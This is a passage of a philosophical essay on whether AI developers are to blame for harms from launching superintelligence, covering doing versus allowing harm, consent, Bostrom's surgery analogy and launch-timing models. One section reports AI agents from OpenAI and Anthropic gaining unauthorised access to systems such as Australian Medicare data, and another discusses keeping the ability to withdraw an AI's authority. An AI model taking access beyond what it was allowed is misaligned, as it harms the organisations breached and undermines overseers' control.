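Some developers might clearly foresee the danger and launch anyway because they expect to save many more people than they endanger. The philosopher Tom Rowe, in *Providing Aid and Foreseeing Harm*, considers whether aid workers who make a similar choice are to blame for the harm that follows. During the East African drought of 2011 and 2012, agencies could often reach hungry people only by paying the militant group al-Shabaab, which wanted to profit from the aid.

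In Rowe's first example, 100 people on an island will die of an illness unless a rescuer brings them medicine. The rescuer carries a virus that is harmless to him and to them but will spread to a smaller island and kill 20 healthy people. Rowe thinks the rescuer is permitted to deliver the medicine. He would save far more people than he killed and would not intend the 20 deaths, so he would not deserve blame, although he might owe an apology.

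Rowe then replaces the virus with a villain. The rescuers can save the 100 by building a bridge, but the villain will use it to reach the smaller island and murder the 20. Rowe argues that these rescuers, like the infected rescuer, are not to blame at all, because the murders are part of the villain's plan, which is separate from theirs. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein judges such helpers more harshly. She agrees that they should not withhold aid to keep their hands clean when it does more good than harm, but she thinks they share responsibility for its predictable effects and describes their hands as "spattered".

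Rowe's argument depends on the infected rescuer being blameless, which a follower of Foot would dispute. The doctors in Foot's hospital case would also save five people for each one killed, without intending the death, but Foot did not think this justified making the gas. If she was right, the infected rescuer should stay away from the islands, and Rowe can't use his case to show that anyone else is blameless.

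The bridge-builders have a better defence, because a murderer did the killing, but few developers could use it. The murderer had his plans before anyone thought of a bridge, whereas a superintelligence's goals would come from its developer's work, even if that work had gone badly. The developer is therefore closer to the man with the virus. The bridge case fits a company if terrorists stole its safe system. Even then, Trusilo and Danks would want to know whether the company could have foreseen the theft and what it had done to prevent it.

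A reply, apparently Rowe's, to a comment on the original post adds that the benefit must exceed the harm by a good margin. Helpers may let 20 people die to save 40, but not 24 to save 25. On this view, helpers who go ahead with too small a margin act wrongly but are still not to blame for the villain's killings. They could, however, be to blame for building the bridge. Similarly, a company could deserve severe blame for delegating too early, even if people never agreed on how far the system's killings were also the company's own.

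### The poisoned teapot

A developer also remains responsible after the launch, as it learns more about what its system is doing. In Hanna's example, a woman who has poisoned someone's tea must warn her victim before she saves strangers from drowning. Her silence would turn the poisoning into a killing, even though she would not be poisoning anyone a second time. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm, and Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) presented it as a largely neglected puzzle.

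The puzzle arises because the duty to warn is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue but weaker than the duty not to kill. Suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over an innocent man lying in the road. Intuitively, she may not do it, even though she will then have killed five people. Ingmar Persson, who also raised the problem, doubts that anything can justify this middle position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own victims than other people's.

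Unruh suggests in *Letting Climate Change* that the poisoner has wronged the drinkers by putting them in danger, and so owes them a special effort to get them out of it. The poisoner's concern is for them, not for her own moral record. She has this duty even if she wasn't at fault. If she took arsenic for sugar because somebody had mislabelled the jar, she should still drive back as soon as she found out, and leave the strangers to drown.

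If Unruh is right, a developer that discovers signs of danger in a running system has stricter duties than a bystander, even if its original tests were honest and thorough. It must warn people and take back the system's authority if it can, and this should come before other good works, including cures for people it never endangered. A new chief executive could not escape these duties by saying that his predecessor ordered the launch, because, on Unruh's view, companies and governments can last long enough to let themselves do harm. A city council that bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway years ago, and now leaves them in place, lets itself cause the resulting accident, as the poisoner does. A pressure group that had no part in the purchase and fails to complain about the switches merely allows the accident.

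Some developers may want to take power back from an AI and be unable to. Nobody deserves blame for failing to do the impossible, so any blame must be for giving up the means earlier. Unruh discusses someone who disables, in advance, the button that would later let her reverse a decision. Unruh finds the case unclear, partly because reversing the decision would stop a rescue as well as a killing. Shutting down an AI could also stop it from saving people as well as from harming them, if hospitals had come to rely on it. That is a reason to think hard before shutting it down, but a poor reason to remove the ability to do so before anyone knows how the system will behave. In another of Unruh's examples, a drinker with a habit of driving home drunk should book a taxi before the evening starts, even if it is expensive. A developer should likewise arrange a way to withdraw an AI's authority before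 granting it any.

### OpenAI and the Medicare breach

In 2026 companies and governments had to assign blame for real but far smaller harms caused by AI agents. On 18 June, during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the government on 10 September. The company said the agent had not accessed any personal health records.

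Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said. He called the breaches accidental and accepted fault mainly for the company's response to them. He said it should have told the people affected much sooner, but had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the inquiry's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in safeguards for their websites, which would leave some of the work of prevention to the potential victims.

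In these accounts of the hearing, nobody blamed the agent. Kwon said people can use agents "in an accidental way", and the politicians were angry at the company. Much of that anger was about the weeks between August and 10 September. This fits the teapot case, because OpenAI had not meant its agent to enter the system in June, but from August it knew what had happened and stayed silent.

Apologies did not settle whether anyone would be penalised. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) raised the question, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported expert support for charging the company. The government began examining whether the breach broke Australian law. An accident may be hard to prosecute, because hacking offences usually require someone to have known that the access was unauthorised.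 The government later accepted its own review in full, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech trade report. AI companies will have to report such incidents immediately, a new regulator will be able to impose sanctions, and ministers will consider reforming the criminal law to cover serious misuse of AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches. Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked other organisations, said it had found no breaches of Australian government systems. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Kwon added that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions", so that companies did not make them all. The request was reasonable, and granting it would also make officials answerable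 for more of what goes wrong.

These events are weak evidence of how people would assign blame after a catastrophe, because the harm was slight and the company was still there to apologise. But they do affect what developers can claim not to have foreseen. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had done things that nobody intended. A company that gives similar agents much broader power has therefore already been warned that they can cause unintended harm.

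### Many hands and a waiting rival

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that Sam Altman did not mention the breach when they met in early September. Kwon said that Altman did not know about it then, although others at OpenAI did. In a large organisation, the people who know about a danger often can't act on it. Porter and colleagues describe this as part of the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a complex system that it is hard to fairly attribute its effects to any one of them.

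One proposal is to separate four kinds of responsibility: being a cause, having duties that come with a role, being liable in law and being morally responsible. Under this proposal, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. After a catastrophe, an engineer who wrote one essential component would meet this definition, and so might an investor whose money paid for the computers. Meeting this definition would reveal little about how much blame either deserved, which depends on what each knew and could have changed.

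Executives would usually deserve the most blame, since they see the warnings and decide on the launch. Engineers may understand the danger better but can rarely stop a launch alone. They can refuse to take part, or tell the public about dangers the executives won't disclose. An investor who read only the accounts has a partial excuse, but loses it if he pressed the company to launch before its tests were finished. Officials whose job was to inspect the system may only have allowed the harm, but they failed in a duty that ordinary citizens never had.

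Porter and colleagues also warn against giving people duties that nobody could perform, such as expecting a human to take over a self-driving car in an instant. Watching a superintelligence and intervening if it misbehaved might be just as impossible. If a supervisor failed at this, the blame would belong mainly to whoever gave her the job and called it a safeguard. Each person's blame also doesn't shrink because others share it. If ten people knowingly roll a car over a man, each is fully to blame for killing him.

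Many engineers sincerely believe they are reducing the danger. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable defended the work on these grounds, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%. A critic answered that people who help elect a politician they believe to be honest still bear some responsibility for cleaning up if he turns out to be a crook. As in the case of the mislabelled jar, good faith can excuse the engineer's original choice, but he still has a duty to help undo the damage.

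The belief that a careful company must keep pace with careless ones leads to the most common excuse, that a rival would have launched anyway. Even if that is true, it does not stop the company's launch from being a cause of the catastrophe. Howard-Snyder's assassin caused a death even though a waiting colleague would otherwise have fired. Under the test that Porter and colleagues use, the assassin's shot was a cause because it completed a set of conditions sufficient for the death, which the colleague never did because he did not shoot.

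The excuse is stronger as a justification. If a company's system really was much safer than its rival's, and launching it was the only way to prevent the rival's launch, the company would resemble the driver who steers a runaway tram towards one man instead of five. It would need good evidence for both claims, and its own opinion of its product is not good evidence, because it has a stake in the answer. The excuse is also somewhat circular when several companies use it, because each launches on the grounds that the others would, and so creates the threat that the others cite in their defence. A company that had never offered to stop if its rivals did could hardly claim that they had left it no choice.

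## Risk, consent and the comparison with surgery

A developer that launches a lethal system kills people, but a surgeon whose patient dies during an operation has also, in a plain sense, killed someone. Nobody blames the surgeon if he operated well and the patient needed the operation and had agreed to it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to such surgery. If the comparison holds, a developer could do harm by launching and still be as blameless as that surgeon.

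### Roulette, surgery and a taxi ride

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and other critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He compares it instead to surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation she might live for several more months, and her risk of dying would rise a little each day. Bypass surgery could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will gain many years in better health. In his working paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people now alive would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version he posted online for discussion, he calls it only "plausible".

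Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride instead. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, but any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

The three analogies differ mainly in what people lose by refusing. The roulette player loses nothing, the passengers lose five minutes and the heart patient loses her life. Häggström accepts that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the billions of lives at stake more than offset the difference. Which analogy fits best also depends on the person. An 85-year-old with heart failure is much like Bostrom's patient. A healthy ten-year-old will also die one day, but she could wait decades for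 the operation, so for her a hurried launch is more like the jump.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a dying patient, but only individual people are dying, and their children replace them. One reader objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to justify risking human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. In the same discussion, Bostrom said he was working out what follows from a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He added that he would not argue that this view is correct.

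### Why a surgeon may cut

A patient's consent matters more than her need in justifying surgery. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will wrongs her even if he saves her life, yet he may take a kidney from a willing donor who gets no health benefit. Expected benefit is enough by itself only when the patient cannot give or refuse consent. For example, if a woman is unconscious with a ruptured artery, the surgeon may assume that she would agree.

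Quinn's defence of the doctrine, which rests on people's say over their own bodies, gives consent the same importance. It would clear a developer if everyone the launch endangered had agreed to it, but not if the developer could show only that those people stood to gain, because humanity, unlike an unconscious patient, can be asked. Another reader of Bostrom's paper added that a failed operation kills only the person who chose it, whereas a failed launch also kills the people who refused.

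### Grandparents and grandchildren

The comparison with surgery is strongest in that most people whom a launch endangers also stand to gain from it, unlike the man trapped on the road in Foot's rescue case. This matters under a principle called ex ante Pareto, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes. Roughly, we ought to choose one option over another if it is better for each person separately, taking uncertainty into account. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching now could meet this condition when compared with never launching, since even a child stands to gain more than a thousand years of life.

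But a developer can also launch later, and people's interests conflict over when. Suppose a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would reduce this to 8%. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying within the year has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch, but only about an 86% chance of surviving both the wait and the later launch. A healthy 20-year-old, who is very unlikely to die during the year, improves her chances from 90% to nearly 92% by waiting. No single launch date is best for both of them, so the comparison with surgery is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay.

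The doctrine of doing and allowing harm seems to favour the young, because hurrying to empower superintelligence would endanger them, while waiting would merely allow more old people to die.

Bostrom points out, on the other side, that many theories of public policy give extra weight to benefits for the badly off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and sick cannot wait for better odds. Bostrom rejects the objection that more years would add little for a person of 80 who has already had a full life. He suspects that late years seem less valuable only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study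 is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether a child who would lose nearly all of hers has the stronger claim.

Many grandparents would refuse a rescue that endangered their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people love their parents too, and he expects the two kinds of concern to roughly cancel out. They may not, since parents commonly make sacrifices for their children that they would never accept in return. Bostrom also worries that if the people who choose the launch date are never very old or very sick, each new group of them may find its own reasons for delay, and the launch may never happen.

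### Asking the patients

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Bostrom's paper that it leaves out much of what people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom's models count quality-adjusted years of life. Kulveit wrote that, in the surgery comparison, the patient's preferences have no place and a utilitarian planner decides when to operate.

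Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the odds to help her. For superintelligence, too, one can work out how each possible date would affect people's interests without saying who ought to choose. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the main question may be how people might nudge that process. On understanding the world, he pointed out that most people already don't know how most devices work, and that AI might explain things better.

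This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it drops consent, the part of the comparison that excuses the surgeon. A cardiologist's estimate of the odds helps a patient decide, but it doesn't give anyone permission to operate on her. A developer that launched because of Bostrom's tables would have such an estimate without the consent of the people it put at risk.

Häggström calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would emphatically reject even 1%. An advocate of an early launch might say that these people are confused about what they want. Häggström considers that paternalistic. He does not always oppose paternalism, but he does when it involves a large chance of killing everyone.

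Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, rather than of everyone, because of a problem he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person can veto a project that affects everybody, no such project will ever go ahead, but without a veto some people will have to live with the project and have no right to opt out, which Hansson would not call informed consent. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it, and in 2025 he thought the world had neither.

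A vote would stop a handful of executives from deciding for eight billion people, but unlike a patient's signature, it would not show that each person at risk had consented. If nine patients on a ward vote for surgery, the surgeon still may not operate on a tenth who refuses. Democracies do impose risks on people who voted against them, for instance when they build power stations or raise speed limits. Those risks are usually small, and someone who objects can often reduce them by moving away or driving less, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence.

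Children cannot consent, and roughly a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Parents may agree to an operation on a child's behalf only for her own good, so they may not volunteer her for a dangerous one because her grandfather needs it. Doctors have a good reason to delay an operation that can safely wait until a child is old enough to decide for herself, and a healthy ten-year-old can wait that long for a cure for ageing.

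A dying patient could object that nobody asked for her consent to the pause, either. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing harm, this objection is weaker than the one against launching without consent, because a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating. The objection is much stronger against a government that forces other developers to pause, which is like preventing another surgeon from operating. If an enforced pause counts as doing harm, a government that requires consent for the launch should also seek it for the pause.

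### The certain death of 97%

In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if they survive its launch. A launch therefore raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that this chance could more generally represent the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader thought the footnote undermined much of the argument.

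The reader compared two launches, the gamble and the cull. The gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. The cull is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years. Each person gets an average of 42 years either way, so in the model, both are slightly better than never launching. The reader expected almost everyone to find the cull abhorrent. But anyone who cares even a little about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the cull would leave about 240 million people to continue humanity. The reader concluded that if the cull is horrible, the gamble is too.

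Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include more considerations. The reader answered that the same swap works at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, Bostrom's basic timing model would favour launching while it was still 32%, and the matching cull would kill about two and a half billion people.

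Bostrom also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. One is that killing random people may differ morally from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the results are the same. The other is that the cull would leave people with radically unequal lives, which matters to anyone who wants equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

His wording makes the gamble sound like something people merely allow. That may suit a government that declines to interfere, but a developer that launches is making the progress, not allowing it. A fair comparison between the gamble and the cull would have the same developer switch on the system in both cases, and the system do the killing. Both launches would then be cases of doing harm. If the cull still seems worse, the difference between doing and allowing cannot be the reason, though it may explain why either launch would be harder to justify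 than waiting.

Fairness explains more, because everyone shares one fate in the gamble, whereas the victims of the cull could complain that others gained from the launch that killed them. But fairness may not explain everything. Suppose a plague is about to kill all of humanity, and a doctor must choose between a vaccine with a 3% chance of saving everyone and another that is certain to save a random 3%. The numbers match the gamble and the cull, but the doctor kills nobody. Many people would probably choose the vaccine that is certain to save someone, although its results are less equal. If so, they object to the cull partly because the developer would launch knowing that it would kill billions of people, while the gambler can still hope to kill nobody, though that hope is a weak excuse when the risk is 97%.

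People who reject both launches may do so for the simpler reason that immediate death is by far the most likely result for each person, even though an average of 42 years sounds like a small gain. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or end it.

### When the harm is only a risk

A strict ban on every act that might kill an innocent person would forbid even driving, as in the paralysis argument. Few acts are certain to kill anyone, so a ban limited to those acts would forbid almost nothing.

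One compromise is to apply the ban only when the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds a threshold, say 10%. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises a difficulty for this idea. Suppose a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows for certain whether he is doing it on purpose. Now suppose there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 6% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either one, because 6% is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 12%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

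Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights protect people individually, not in aggregate. Each skier has the same complaint, about the 6% chance that he is innocent, whether or not someone also shoots the other, and nobody has a separate complaint about the combined 12%.

This is a good answer for the skiers, because the two risks fall on different people, but successive AI systems endanger the same people each time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would pass 50% with the 35th release. So the limit would have to apply to the combined risk from all developers, and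 no company could tell that it was within the limit by testing only its own system.

A threshold also makes tiny differences in risk decisive. If launching is absolutely forbidden above a 2% risk, a developer may launch at 1.9% for a modest benefit but not at 2.1% to save a billion lives.

*In Dubious Battle*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, rejects thresholds for killing under uncertainty in favor of treating the ethics of killing as part of a broader theory of decisions. In the simplest such theory, the weight against a possible killing is proportional to its probability. If killing one person is as bad as letting five die, a 1% chance of killing her is as bad as a 5% chance of letting one person die. This theory allows people to drive, and it removes the puzzle about the skiers, because shooting both is twice as bad as shooting one.

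An absolutist, who thinks that no number of lives saved could justify a killing, cannot use this method, because even a tiny fraction of an infinite weight is infinite. Discounting by probability also fails to distinguish the gamble from the cull, since the expected number of killings is the same in both. The individualism of Aboodi and colleagues doesn't obviously help, because each person faces a 97% chance of death in either case.

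Someone who thinks the cull is worse could say that the objection to killing grows faster than the probability of killing. A developer that knows it will kill people has accepted their deaths as part of its plan, whereas one that takes a small risk can sincerely plan for everybody to survive. But this view is awkward too, because it makes a 1% chance of killing everyone easier to justify than the certain killing of 80 million people, although only the 1% chance could end humanity.

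### Gamblers who win

Suppose a company launches a system that, on the evidence, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Diseases disappear and crowds cheer the chief executive. In another possible world, the company launches on the same evidence and everyone dies. People tend to judge a person by results he couldn't control, which philosophers call moral luck. For example, a drunk driver who gets home safely may lose his licence, while one who hits a child on the same road goes to prison.

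An example by the philosopher Frank Jackson suggests that the company that wins is no better than the one that loses. A doctor, Jill, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot find out which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that we would blame her for prescribing B or C even if she happened to pick the cure. Quinn's view that blame depends on motive and expected harm supports the same verdict. The company that loses is to blame for more deaths but is no more to blame for its choice.

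If a company gambles with everyone's life and kills everyone, nobody is left to judge it. People can therefore judge only the gambles that succeed. If they excuse those because no harm resulted, they will excuse every such gamble they can judge.

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought ignition very unlikely. Their report called further work "highly desirable", but the test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know it then. Their best defence is that they had looked into the danger and had good reasons to think it tiny. If their evidence had put the chance at one in ten, going ahead would have been grossly reckless,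 even though the test was in fact safe. Likewise, whether a system is safe or lethal may be settled before anyone switches it on, and a 10% risk may only reflect what its developers do not know. A company that launches at those odds cannot excuse itself by saying later that the system was safe.

Jackson's example is also a defence of people who wait. When Jill prescribes drug A, she knows that she is passing over a better drug. Her caution will look like a mistake once somebody identifies the cure, but it was still the right choice. Similarly, if a company holds back a system on strong evidence of danger and the system turns out to have been safe, the deaths during the wait will look pointless in hindsight, but the company does not deserve blame for them. It would deserve blame if it had held the system back for trivial reasons, even if the system later proved lethal and people were grateful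 for the delay.

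## How far the distinction would move the launch date

A company that rightly holds back a dangerous system must still decide for how long. The doctrine of doing and allowing cannot settle this without a figure for how much worse it is to kill people than to let them die, and few philosophers offer one. Bostrom's models give a year of life lost to a failed launch the same weight as a year lost to waiting. Weighting the first more heavily shows how far the doctrine would move the launch date.

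### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Launching at once is therefore better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The upper limit on x is 97.1%. The 40 years are roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), and Bostrom later said he chose 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily". The limit rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good, and falls to 33.3% if success adds only 20 years to the 40.

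Another way to write the same condition is to compare gains with losses. Success adds 1,360 years to each life and failure takes away 40, so the launch is worthwhile if (1 − x) × 1,360 > x × 40. Someone who accepts the doctrine would want the 40 years to count for more, because the developer takes them by killing people. Let the doing weight, w, be the number of times more a harm counts when someone does it than when someone allows it. The launch is then worthwhile only if

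x < 1,360 / (1,360 + 40w).

The doing weight is an illustration added here. Bostrom's models do not include one, and the values below are round numbers, not anyone's estimate.

| Doing weight (w) | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 1,360 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 77.3% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25.4% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.05% |

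If success adds 1,360 years to each person's life, even someone who thinks killing is 100 times worse than letting die should accept a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Each person stands to gain 34 times the 40 years they could lose, so the acceptable risk falls to 50% only when killing counts as 34 times worse than letting die. If success adds only 20 years, counting killing as 10 times worse is enough to rule out a 5% risk. How much the distinction matters therefore depends heavily on the empirical question of how far medicine could extend life.

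Kamm's point about what victims lose is a reason to apply the weight only to the 40 years, which people would have had without the developer's help.

### Choosing a date

A developer can also wait for a safer launch. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has the same chance of dying in each year before the launch, m = 1/40, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the continuous rate of decline is k = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

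Let p be the risk on the day of the launch, V₀ the 40 years a person can expect without superintelligence, and V₁ the 1,400 years they can expect after a successful launch. With the doing weight included, launching is worth

(1 − p)V₁ − p(w − 1)V₀

to each person still alive. The weight appears as w − 1 because a person who dies in the launch already gets no further years, so the model has counted that loss once.

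Waiting has three effects, measured here as yearly rates. Each person lives through the year of waiting, which adds 1. Each has a chance m of dying and missing the launch, which subtracts m times its value. And the risk falls by kp, which adds kp(V₁ + (w − 1)V₀). The developer should launch when these effects add up to zero, which happens when the risk has fallen to

p = (mV₁ − 1) / ((m + k)(V₁ + (w − 1)V₀)).

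With a weight of 1, this works out at 18.6%. A starting risk of 20% falls to that level after 8.1 months, the same wait as in Bostrom's table. The rule also confirms a correction by a reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is about 31.4 years.

The next table shows the waits when the risk starts at 20%. The last column is for faster progress, with the risk halving every year.

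| Doing weight (w) | Risk at launch, falling 10% a year | Wait, falling 10% a year | Wait, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 14.8% | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 4.9% | 13.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 32.8 years | 7.4 years |

If some waiting would be worthwhile even without the extra weight, a weight of w adds ln(1 + (w − 1)/35)/k years to the wait, whatever the starting risk. A weight of five adds about one year if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the risk halves every year, even a weight of 1,000 adds less than five years, because the risk soon falls to a level that a cautious developer would accept. The effect is more erratic when progress is very slow. If a 20% risk falls by only 1% a year, the developer should launch immediately at a weight of 1 or 10, wait ten years at a weight of 100, and wait more than two centuries at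 a weight of 1,000.

Some of Bostrom's other assumptions move the launch date about as much as a weight of 10 does. In the example with a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If he also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If he then adds that each extra year of life matters less to people who already have many, the best wait becomes 1.1 years. So two people who give killing the same weight could still disagree by a couple of years about the date.

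Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a developer has a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. From a starting risk of 20%, he finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, which ends just as the rate drops to 5%. If the simple timing rule uses this schedule, any doing weight up to about 70 leaves the date unchanged, because the rapid progress is worth waiting for at any of these weights and the slower progress after it only at higher ones. So someone who thinks killing is 50 times worse than letting die could choose the same date as a consequentialist.

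### When the deaths of delay carry the same weight

All these figures assume that the developer merely allows the deaths that occur while it waits. On some accounts of blocked rescue, however, a government that enforces a delay kills the patients whom the system would have saved. If so, their losses should carry the doing weight as well. In the choice between launching now and never, the condition becomes

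(1 − x) × 1,360w > x × 40w.

The weight cancels, and the limit returns to 97.1% whether killing is twice or a thousand times as bad as letting die.

The same happens with the timing rule. When w is 1, the rule says that the developer should launch once

kpV₁ = m(1 − p)V₁ − 1.

The left side is the expected number of years of life per person that another year of safety work would save. The right side is the expected number lost per person to deaths during that year, minus the year that people live while they wait. If the weight multiplies both sides in full, it cancels again, and the best wait is still 8.1 months. Someone who believes both that killing is much worse than letting die and that an enforced delay kills should therefore choose the same date as someone who rejects the doctrine.

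If an enforced delay only enables deaths, those deaths might have a weight between the weights for causing and allowing deaths. For the choice between launching now and never launching, only the ratio of the weights matters. With a weight of 10 for deaths from the launch and 5 for deaths from the ban, the highest acceptable risk is 94.4%, the same as with weights of 2 and 1.

### Thresholds instead of weights

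Many defenders of the doctrine would express it as a constraint, or a ban on certain kinds of act, rather than as a weight. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give the example of Roman Catholic moral theology, which has traditionally held that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists think that a constraint may be broken, especially when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a threshold constraint as a ban that holds only up to a certain point.

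In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore distinguish two kinds of threshold. In the simple version, the ban on an act no longer applies once a fixed amount of harm is at stake. In the sliding-scale version, that amount depends on how serious the forbidden act is.

A fixed threshold is hard to apply to a choice of date. Suppose someone holds that a developer may risk killing people only to prevent at least 100 million deaths. If the alternative is never launching, billions of people will eventually die, so the developer may launch. But if the alternative is waiting one more year, at most about 62 million people will die during the wait, so the developer may not launch. The same reasoning applies every year, so the launch never happens. Someone who holds a fixed threshold can avoid this result by comparing whole plans rather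 than single years.

A sliding scale seems closer to a weight. Suppose a launch is permissible only if its expected benefit, compared with never launching, is at least w times the expected loss to the people it kills. The highest acceptable risks are then the same as in the first table. But once a launch meets that requirement, the developer can choose the date by outcomes alone, whereas a weight would give the developer an extra reason to reduce the risk further.

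The wait can be much shorter if w is treated as a threshold rather than a weight. At a starting risk of 20%, a launch already meets the threshold requirement if w is 10 or 100, since the limits on risk are 77.3% and 25.4%. The developer would therefore launch after about eight months, as if there were no constraint. If w is 1,000, it would have to wait about 17 years for the risk to fall to 3.3%, compared with almost 33 years if w were a weight. Two people who agree that killing is 100 times harder to justify than letting die could therefore choose dates more than 12 years apart if one treats that number as a threshold and the other treats it as a weight.

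An absolute ban on imposing any risk of killing would prevent the developer from ever launching, because in the model the risk never reaches zero. If the ban covered only intentional killing, the launch date would not change.

### Mortality, later launches and future generations

The waits in Bostrom's model are short partly because he assumes a high rate of ordinary deaths. A constant yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is consistent with an average of 40 remaining years, but it is about three times the present world rate of 0.8%. In the model, 28% of the people now alive would die during a 13.4-year wait, whereas only about 10% would at today's rate. If the death rate m is 0.8%, the best wait from a 20% risk is almost 11 years even with a doing weight of 1. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. This correction moves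 the launch date almost as far as a doing weight of 100 does, without relying on the difference between killing and letting die.

The doing weight may also apply to too few years. A person who dies in a failed launch in 2030 might otherwise have lived to benefit from a safer one in 2040. If another company would have carried out the later launch, he would have received those benefits without help from the company that killed him. By Kamm's reasoning, the killing then deprived him of much more than 40 years. If the weight applied to all 1,400 years, a weight of 10 would justify waiting about 22.5 years instead of 2.8. The 22.5-year figure is an upper limit, since he might have died before the later launch or because of it.

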